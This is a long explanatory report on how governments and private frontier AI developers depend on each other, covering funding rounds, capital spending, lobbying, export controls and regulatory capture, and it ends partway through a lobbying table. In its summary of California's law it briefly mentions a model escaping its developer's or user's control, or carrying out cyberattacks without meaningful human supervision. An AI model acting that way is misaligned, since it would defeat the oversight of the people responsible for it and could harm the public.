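# Governments and private developers in frontier AI: state strategy, private capital and the control of dual-use technology

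## Who builds frontier AI and what governments want from it

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI models, mostly with private money. Governments want those models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, grow their economies and compete with rivals. They also fear that criminals or hostile states could misuse them. Because the companies own the models and governments make the laws, each side needs things that only the other can provide.

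A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or China's DeepSeek. This definition shifts as models improve, but lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check in advance. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that the Federal Register published in June, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Computing operations are easier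 to measure than abilities but are a poorer guide to danger, and a model could well meet only one of the two definitions.

Frontier models are also dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military or security uses. Regulators can classify many older dual-use technologies by their physical properties. They can describe a missile by its range and payload, and a part by the missiles it fits. A uranium centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but an inspector can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium. A general-purpose model has no comparable property to measure, and the same model can draft contracts, repair payroll software and look for a way into an enemy's network. Developers don't design these abilities one by one. They discover many of them by testing after training, and users can add to them with further training or better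 tools. Even full access to a model doesn't show regulators everything it can do. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a particular output.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreign observers assess both the technology and the country that holds it, including how far private firms there must obey the state and how closely civilian and military industry work together. The closer those ties are, the less a civilian label reassures them. Kot bases this on a single case, American export policy towards China since the 1990s, and warns against reading too much into it. But the reasoning is not specific to China. A Chinese analyst who watched the Pentagon give commercial models to its whole workforce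 could reach the same conclusion about American developers.

### How a developer raises its money

Google funds Google DeepMind from the profits of its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such parent and grew as venture-backed companies, which sell shares to outside investors long before they make a profit. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips and the equipment that makes them, cloud data centres, models, and the applications people use. A developer trains models and sells applications, but it buys or rents most of the chips and data-centre capacity it needs, at enormous cost and well before the income arrives.

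In the spring of 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so the new investors together were buying about a seventh of its shares. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Other investors provided the remaining tenth or so of the money. CFOtech UK's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) lists venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, large asset managers, and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

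A headline sum of this kind includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid. The Information pointed out that Amazon was paying only $15 billion at the outset and that SoftBank would pay in three instalments. Amazon will pay its other $35 billion only if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or reaches a technological milestone. OpenAI has since moved its listing to the first half of 2027, and weak investor interest made it cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first, the later listing also delays Amazon's remaining $35 billion.

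Cloud and chip companies both invest in AI developers and supply them. IFR's *OpenAI secures US$110bn as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank go all-in* (2026) describes Amazon's investment as part of a wider deal that secures OpenAI as a cloud customer, and Nvidia's as tied to OpenAI's commitment to buy more of its chips. Some of the money these companies invest therefore returns to them as sales. Both sides gain from this while demand grows, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

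Frontier AI relies on borrowed money at several points, and sometimes the borrower is an investor rather than the developer. SoftBank expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion, for a stake of roughly 13%. Verdict reported that SoftBank would at first pay for the latest part with bridge loans, short-term debts meant to be replaced with longer-term finance. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank would still owe its lenders.

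Developers also earn revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to run their models. Anthropic's prospectus for a planned share listing gives the fullest picture. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) also reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company then took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, well above the September figure of $518 billion in Almazora's headline. The weak point, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, is that the company must pay for the computing whether or not it needs it,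 while its customers can leave at any time.

Backers expect different things in return. Venture investors and pension funds want shares they can later sell for more, which is why a stock-market listing matters so much. Suppliers want that too, but they also want a large customer for years to come. Lenders want repayment on fixed dates. None of them necessarily gets control. On Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. But all these expectations push developers towards rapid growth and frequent releases. A government that asks a developer to hold back a model or give up a market is therefore asking it to disappoint backers to whom it has made promises.

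### When the state paid first

Officials like to compare AI with earlier national efforts. In the Action Plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS excerpted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration recalled how America "won the space race". The federal government paid practically the whole cost of the atomic bomb, about $2 billion in wartime dollars, and of the Apollo moon programme, about $25 billion. Companies such as DuPont and North American Aviation did much of the work as contractors. Funding for the early internet was more mixed. The Defense Department paid for essentially all of the ARPANET, the internet's first large network, from 1969. The National Science Foundation paid much of the cost of the network that followed, with contributions from IBM and the telephone company MCI, and commercial carriers took over the backbone only in the mid-1990s. By contrast,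 private money pays for nearly all of the training and data centres for frontier models, although public grants supported much of the university research behind them. A government that pays first can own the facilities and set the rules of secrecy from the beginning, while one that arrives after private investors has to buy, persuade or regulate.

The United States has made this arrangement its policy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) directs agencies to spend research money where it can "complement rather than compete with private sector investment", and to carry more of the burden where there is little profit to attract anyone else. It also acknowledges that private firms have critical capabilities "that the government does not possess".

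### What governments say they want

The military aim is the most concrete. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which the secretary ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The secretary wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and AI tools available to three million military and civilian staff. Commanders were to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a model does and what its makers and users intend. The department planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were already spending on computing power. The strategy also included a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

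Leading rivals is a separate aim from building strong military AI, since a country could have excellent military AI and still come second. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) counts it a vital interest that American technology and standards "drive the world forward". President Trump's preamble to the Action Plan, quoted by Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials have an economic reason for wanting this lead, since they expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the standards that everyone else builds on and to collect the profits.

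Economic growth matters for its own sake, but the White House also called the economy "the necessary foundation of our military". That reasoning lets officials treat almost any commercial success as a security gain.

Protection against misuse means preventing both the theft of models or the research behind them and harm done with the models themselves. California's law is unusually exact about such harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

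Governments also want independence from foreign suppliers, which conflicts with other countries' ambitions to supply the world. For the United States, this mostly means moving supply chains home or to trusted partners and keeping adversaries' equipment out of critical systems. Other governments often worry about depending on American companies. Sitaraman and Parek studied public AI programmes in nine jurisdictions, from India to the European Union, and found that many governments had grown wary of leaving AI development to large foreign technology firms.

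The US government's own aims also conflict. *America's AI Action Plan*, the official summary of the 2025 plan, lists both exporting American AI to allies and enforcing export controls on computing hardware more strictly. Rapid military adoption leaves less time to test for misuse. Strategies record the goals officials want to be seen as having, but they don't allocate money, and the White House dismissed previous administrations' strategies as "laundry lists of wishes".

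### Who acts for the United States

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes strategies, sets research priorities with the budget office and keeps the government's list of critical technologies. It issues no licences and buys no models, so its influence depends on whether the agencies with money and legal powers follow its lead.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use items. These controls forbid sending a technology to certain places, persons or uses without a licence. BIS can tighten or loosen them quickly. In January 2026, for example, it used an interim rule to ease them for drones going to allies. The bureau also runs a programme to keep foreign adversaries out of American communications and information systems. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models, including Chinese ones,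 but cannot by itself stop a release.

The Defense Department influences AI developers mainly through purchasing. It decides which models its staff may use and on what contract terms, and it can sign "other transaction" agreements, which avoid much of the ordinary procurement process. It also has expertise in testing models' cyberattack capabilities, because the National Security Agency is part of the department.

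Congress funds all these bodies and writes the statutes under which they act. It required the 2026 science and technology strategy in the CHIPS and Science Act, and in 2025 it wrote into law limits on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. The White House needs its cooperation to widen the government's review of foreign investment in American companies. For frontier models, though, the agencies rely largely on powers that Congress granted before such models existed, including those in the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

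## How far governments depend on private capital

A government depends on a product or supplier when replacing it would be very expensive or take a long time. The amount it spends is a poor measure of this dependence. An army can spend heavily on diesel and still change refiners within weeks, while a cheap part that only one factory makes can delay a whole weapons programme. Dependence on a single company also differs from dependence on the whole industry. An agency that loses one developer's model can usually switch to a competitor's, which gives it some bargaining power over each company, but it has no similar alternative to the industry as a whole.

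The industry provides money, chips and data centres, skilled people, and practical knowledge of how to train a frontier model, much of it unpublished. Money is probably the easiest of the four for the United States to replace, though it attracts the most attention because the sums are so large.

### The money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. A wider count by the data company FactSet comes to nearly $800 billion for the year because it includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026).

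Developers raise money of their own. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing in November and another $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The $65 billion it raised in May brings the total to about $183 billion. After raising $122 billion in the spring, OpenAI sought up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put the amount raised by early November at $11 billion. A week later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC's figure of $15 billion, but in December Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) still put the amount at about $11 billion. Adding the developers' funds to the cloud companies' investments would count some dollars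 twice, because developers pay much of what they raise to cloud companies as rent.

Public spending is much smaller. The federal government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development in all fields, slightly less than the four companies invested in a single quarter. Defence AI spending is harder to count because much of it is included in the budgets of weapons programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than the four companies invest in an average week. Most of that request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

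A single developer costs far less than the whole build-out. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, or about $70 billion a year at that rate. Total federal spending was about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, which gives these shares:

| Yearly sum | Amount | Share of federal spending |
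|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 10% |
| Federal research and development, all fields | about $200 billion | about 3% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses at the third-quarter rate | about $70 billion | about 1% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | about 0.2% |

Replacing one year of the four companies' investment, $730 billion, would take about 10% of the $7 trillion federal budget. NASA's share of the budget at the height of the Apollo programme was about 4.4%. If Congress borrowed the whole sum, it would increase the 2025 deficit of roughly $1.8 trillion by about two-fifths, and it would have to borrow again the next year. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

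A tenth of the federal budget overstates what a government would need for its own purposes. The companies build all over the world, mostly to serve paying customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. A state that wanted only one frontier developer of its own would spend closer to what Anthropic does, and even that includes the cost of running models for thousands of businesses. Congress could find $70 billion, or 1% of the federal budget, if it thought the matter urgent. The same sum would be around 4% of all British public spending, and most other countries could not afford it.

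### Chips, people and know-how

Even a government with enough money would have to wait for the equipment. Microsoft cut its investment forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Buyers who need capacity quickly also pay more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A government that entered this market with hundreds of billions of dollars would mostly push up prices at first.

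The Department of Energy signed the contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 44,000 processors for simulating nuclear weapons, in 2019, and the machine went into full service about five years later. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took about four months to install 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis. The comparison is a little unfair, since El Capitan's designers were waiting for a chip that did not yet exist, while xAI bought a standard product and brought in gas turbines to power it. Still, it suggests that a government would do better to hire a company to build its data centre than to use its normal procurement process.

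Replacing the chip supply itself would take longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Even with decades of experience, it needed about four years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in 2020 to starting volume production there in late 2024. In an emergency the United States has a quicker option, because the Defense Production Act lets officials put government orders ahead of private ones. That could secure enough chips for an urgent military project within months, but it would take them from private customers and would not increase the country's total supply.

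Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many of them were born abroad. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered a handful of researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The government can pay more through special hiring rules and contractors, and some people would take a large pay cut to serve their country, as many physicists did during the Second World War. But training new researchers takes five years or more, so in the short run a government could only recruit from the developers, which would weaken the industry it relied on.

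Know-how is the hardest of the four to price. It includes which training methods failed, how to clean data, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. Most of it exists in a company's code and in the habits of its teams, so a government that hired individual experts would get only part of it. Private newcomers give a rough idea of how long a government would need to catch up. Musk founded xAI in 2023, hired people from established developers, and had a model close to the frontier in early 2025. Meta had far more money and years of research behind it, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users that spring. A government could therefore hope to catch up in about two years at best, and it might fail even after spending the money.

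### What developers need from governments

Developers need things that no investor can provide. A large data-centre campus can draw a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and it needs land, building permits and a connection to the grid. Developers need visas for foreign researchers, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. They also need export licences for controlled technology and, sometimes, public contracts. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) adds public computing power, research grants and public datasets to the list and argues that the public should receive something in return for such support.

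CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) proposes attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. Delay costs a developer more each month, so officials who can grant or withhold permits have influence. But these powers are divided among different bodies. Local councils decide on land use, state regulators and utilities handle most grid connections, and federal departments deal with visas and exports. The Pentagon cannot offer a faster grid connection in exchange for better contract terms, and counties usually reject data centres over noise and electricity bills, not national strategy.

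Purchasing power alone gives governments little leverage over frontier AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $1,382 million, so the maximum value of its contract equalled about two weeks of sales. By the third quarter of 2026 its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold to $16,956 million, and $200 million equalled about 26 hours of sales.

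This arithmetic leaves out customers who follow the government's lead. A bank or a defence supplier may drop a developer that Washington distrusts, and a foreign ministry may prefer one that the Pentagon uses. CNAS counts government as only one of four possible markets for AI, beside businesses, consumers and developers' own internal use, but regards it as a cautious buyer that can encourage safer products. Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risk factors, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have to list such risks whether or not they are likely, so the warning is weak evidence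 of how probable the harm is. But Anthropic would have had little reason to single out the Pentagon if it stood to lose only a day's revenue.

### When investors lose confidence

A government strategy that relies on private capital is exposed to changes in investor confidence. At the end of October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day, about $500 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called it the worst trading day in the company's history. Although Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, investors were worried about the cost of its data centres and about Google's search business, which had grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% late the same day, while Microsoft's had risen by about 4% the evening before. The American AI build-out therefore depends partly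 on the performance of search advertising, which defence planners cannot influence.

Share prices matter more than they did a year ago because the companies have less spare cash. In the year to September 2026 the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Managers largely decided the pace of building when these companies paid for data centres out of profits, but lenders now increasingly influence it too.

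The Bank of England estimated in November that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank put the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reported an earlier estimate of about $450 billion of AI debt issued in the year to October, which presumably covers more kinds of borrower or loan.

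The Bank of England (2026), in its *Financial Stability Report*, described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one market had become more likely to spread to others. It is opaque partly because companies borrow through separate legal entities, which they support with leases, guarantees and promises to buy capacity, so outsiders struggle to see who would have to pay if AI revenue fell short. The Bank was also concerned that rising public debt leaves governments less room to respond to a shock, and that investors who lost heavily on AI shares might have to sell government bonds too. A government could then find it harder to borrow just when it wanted to replace private money, although in many past panics investors have rushed to buy American government debt.

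Private funding for AI has continued so far. The four companies barely changed their spending plans after the October falls. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week of Anthropic's listing, yet Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had proposed. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI, however, has been slow to raise money. Investors seem to have become more selective about prices and companies while remaining willing to fund the industry.

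Dependence on private investment could affect policy well before any collapse. It gives officials a reason to avoid rules that might deter investors, and developers a reason to remind them of that risk. CNAS warns that if one provider became "too big to fail", the government would lose some of its power to protect national security and would come under pressure to rescue the company with loan guarantees or by buying shares.

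### If the money stopped for two years

If nobody bought new shares in AI companies or lent them money for two years, while existing customers kept paying, the cloud companies would slow their investment but not stop it, since their businesses still covered it over the past year. Their shareholders would press for deep cuts, and the newest and largest data centres would probably be cut first.

Developers would fare very differently. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its listing and private share sale then raised another $117.6 billion before fees. On paper, the total would cover almost four years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. But a bank might withdraw the credit, and the company has signed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, on the assumption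 that it will keep growing. OpenAI would be waiting to list on the stock market with no buyers for its shares. Smaller developers would close or sell themselves to cloud companies, leaving the government with fewer suppliers.

The state would mainly lose the next generation of models and the data centres to train them, along with tax revenue and some economic growth. It could still use most of what already existed. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty, so most of the equipment would still work after two years without investment. Researchers would stay in the country if they could find other jobs there, though some know-how would be lost as teams broke up. Existing models would continue to run, but they belong to the developers, and a bankruptcy court could sell them to pay creditors. Kalash suggests that governments use the support they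 give to obtain guarantees of continued service for critical public uses, and have essential model infrastructure held in escrow by a third party in case the company fails. A government that had arranged this beforehand would lose much less.

A slump would also make it cheaper for a state to replace private capacity. Chips and half-finished data centres would be for sale, and researchers would be easier to hire. A state that could still borrow might build in two years what it could not have bought at a reasonable price during the boom. It would therefore depend least on private capital after private investment had collapsed.

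A loss of investor confidence would affect a rival such as China differently. Chinese developers also use private money, but state banks and public funds can keep lending when expected profits disappear, and companies such as Alibaba can support AI work from their other businesses. China is limited more by its supply of advanced chips, which a loss of confidence on Wall Street would not increase, except perhaps by making second-hand chips easier to find. If investors withdrew from AI everywhere, American developers would lose more funding than Chinese ones but still have far more computing power, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. If investors withdrew only from American companies, the outcome could be much worse for the United States, because the best Chinese models are only months behind and two years might be enough for them to catch up.

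## Whether a developer's commercial success is a national interest

A company that a government would struggle to replace can argue that whatever helps the company also helps the country. American developers argued this openly in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will be much more powerful than its rivals.
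2. Only private companies can supply that lead.
3. Companies can stay ahead only if they have large markets and good profits.
4. The state should therefore advance their commercial interests.

### How much power a lead brings

Anthropic (2025) told the White House that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and compared such a system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If a state had such a system before its rivals did, it could do research, design weapons and break into networks faster than they could.

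The value of a national lead in AI depends on how long rivals take to catch up. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. He thought it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained their models on the outputs of American ones. A lead of this length matters only if a country can use it to do something that rivals cannot later undo. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the contest no longer depends on the best technical scores, since China is concentrating on cheap, practical applications. China can also restrict the rare earths that American defence manufacturers need, however good American models are.

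OpenAI (2025) told the White House that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, the gap in intelligence between two developers' models is k × log(R₁/R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the developers' resources and k is a constant. A developer with three times its rival's resources keeps the same lead if both increase their resources tenfold, but it needs nine times the rival's resources to double that lead. OpenAI also estimated that the cost of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, so a lead fades quickly as poorer rivals become able to afford what only the richest can afford now.

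But OpenAI also believes, without having offered evidence, that the value of each further step in intelligence grows extremely fast, which would make even a small lead valuable. Its observation that models are improving faster is easier to check, and implies that a six-month lead now represents more progress than it once did. The claim that a small lead is valuable seems most convincing for hacking, where whoever finds a flaw first can exploit or repair it, and less convincing for national power as a whole.

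### What companies need in order to lead

The American government would need about two years at best to build a competitive developer of its own, so in the short run only private companies can keep the United States in the lead. This makes the industry indispensable, but not any one company while others are close behind. Those who see a developer's commercial success as a national interest can reply that there are only a handful of frontier developers, and that each one lost leaves the government with fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. That is a good reason to keep several developers in business, though the largest of them may not want this.

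OpenAI urged officials to look at export policy through a "commercial growth lens" and to count nearly the whole world outside China as potential customers. Revenue helps pay for the next model, and countries that build on American systems are less likely to build on Chinese ones. However, a sale to a rival can raise a company's income while shortening the country's lead. Profits also haven't been necessary so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on investors' money. Those investors probably expected profits later and would invest less if governments closed off markets in general, but this doesn't show that a developer needs any particular market.

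Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. The premises justify only help that a company needs to stay ahead, on terms the public can accept, and companies want much more than that. OpenAI claimed that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if developers had to pay for licences. Companies that raise tens of billions of dollars could pay large sums for data, though smaller newcomers might not be able to.

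### What companies asked for and what they got

OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily share what they knew about their models' abilities and risks. In return, the federal government would give them classified intelligence about threats, make government contracts easier to win and shield them from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. It also wanted federal guarantees and credit for data centres, government commitments to buy computing power, and priority orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act.

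Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, government testing of models for national security risks, and much wider use of AI by federal agencies. It also wanted stricter export controls on chips and more money for BIS to enforce them. Google wanted to avoid liability when customers misuse a model, according to Platformer. Meta opposed export controls on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wanted an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted material is fair use. Just Security found that submissions from companies and other organisations converged on energy, export controls and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

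The Action Plan that followed in July 2025 gave the companies much of what they had asked for. It promised faster permits for data centres and power supplies, wider federal use of AI and support for open-weight models, but it left copyright to the courts. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that it was pleased with the plan and sent further recommendations.

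In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and OpenAI had noted that preemption requires an act of Congress. Companies therefore gained less than some accounts suggest, such as Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which describes the order as a moratorium on AI regulation.

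A policy can match a company's request without being caused by it. The companies may have won so much partly because they asked for what the administration wanted anyway. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a month before the submissions were due, and Platformer observed that officials had already made clear what they would support.

### When companies disagree

According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest in the spring of 2025 that China should have leading American AI chips. Within months, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump to lift a ban on selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if China has none. Anthropic had asked for H20 sales to be restricted, warning that the chip, though weaker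 than Nvidia's H100 for initial training, was excellent at generating text, which developers need for reinforcement learning, a method of improving models by trial and error.

Each company's view of the national interest matched its own business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells in China. Anthropic sells no chips, competes with the Chinese developers who want Nvidia's, and might pay less for computing power if there were fewer buyers. Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic, so the two are not simply opponents. A government that set out only to advance its companies' commercial interests would have to both allow the sales for Nvidia and forbid them for Anthropic. Officials need a measure of the national interest that is independent of both companies, such as how many months ahead American models are, and an estimate of how a sale would change it.

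The H20 episode gave neither side a clear victory. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term then wrote to him that the sales endangered America's military and economic lead. Lutnick's remark so offended Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the chip, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. The policy of making China dependent on American technology had started badly. But Chinese developers had also built competitive models while the controls were in force, so Anthropic could not show that the controls had stopped them.

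Open-weight models divide the industry differently. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and asked the government to consider banning Chinese models. The passage on bans in OpenAI's submission was narrower, suggesting that data centres in friendly countries should not use Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. DeepSeek gives its models away, so even a narrow ban would remove a competitor that charges nothing. Meta, which then gave away its own Llama models, argued that controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the standard the world builds on. As Platformer pointed out, Meta didn't mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would help both OpenAI and Meta, whereas limits on American ones would help only developers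 that keep their models closed. OpenAI did not ask for such limits, and said the country needed both open and closed models.

None of these companies can speak for the nation on a question that affects its own revenue, although any of them may be right. Officials could reasonably give more weight to a company that argues against its own interest. Anthropic, for example, wrote that the law should require developers like itself to test their models if there is evidence of critical security risks. Even then, a rule that costs a large company money can put a small rival out of business. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

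### Shared interests, bargains and capture

A policy that suits a company can come about in several ways. The government and the company may want the same thing, or they may have struck a bargain, each giving up something it wanted to keep. Or the company may have captured the policy, so that it serves the regulated companies at the expense of its stated public aim. Capture doesn't always mean weak rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the word for AI because big companies created the rules themselves and had no need to capture them. But a bad rule that a company wrote itself harms the public just as much as a good rule that a company took over.

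If the interests coincide, we would expect officials to have wanted the policy before the company lobbied for it, and to keep it after it stops suiting the company. If the policy is part of a bargain, we would expect the bargain to have terms, and the government to withdraw its side if the company fails to deliver. Capture is harder to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter requires an investigator to define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's wishes, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Records of donations and meetings help only with the last requirement.

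The administration and the developers seem to have wanted the same thing on electricity and permits from the start, but people who live near data centres often don't. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. OpenAI's proposed exchange is framed as a bargain, but participation would be voluntary, and a company that already wanted government contracts would give up little.

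The H20 decision looks more like capture, because the president changed course after a chief executive lobbied him personally, and security experts protested that the change defeated the policy's purpose. But Lutnick argued that the sales would serve that purpose, and Trump wanted the government to receive 15% of the revenue, which resembles a bargain. The order against state laws raises a different concern because it gave a leading role to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. According to Issue One, he and the investment firm Craft Ventures still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the investments caused the order.

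The strongest evidence against general capture is that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the government had also delayed an OpenAI release. An industry that controlled the administration would be unlikely to have let this happen to two of its leading developers.

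### Lobbying

By Issue One's count, which leaves out Amazon and Anthropic, eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 to $4.95 million in the year it won back the right to sell the H20. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once that year.

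The table's figures come from Issue One, Axios and, for Nvidia and Anthropic in the second quarter, *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. Google's 2025 figure covers its parent company, Alphabet.

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
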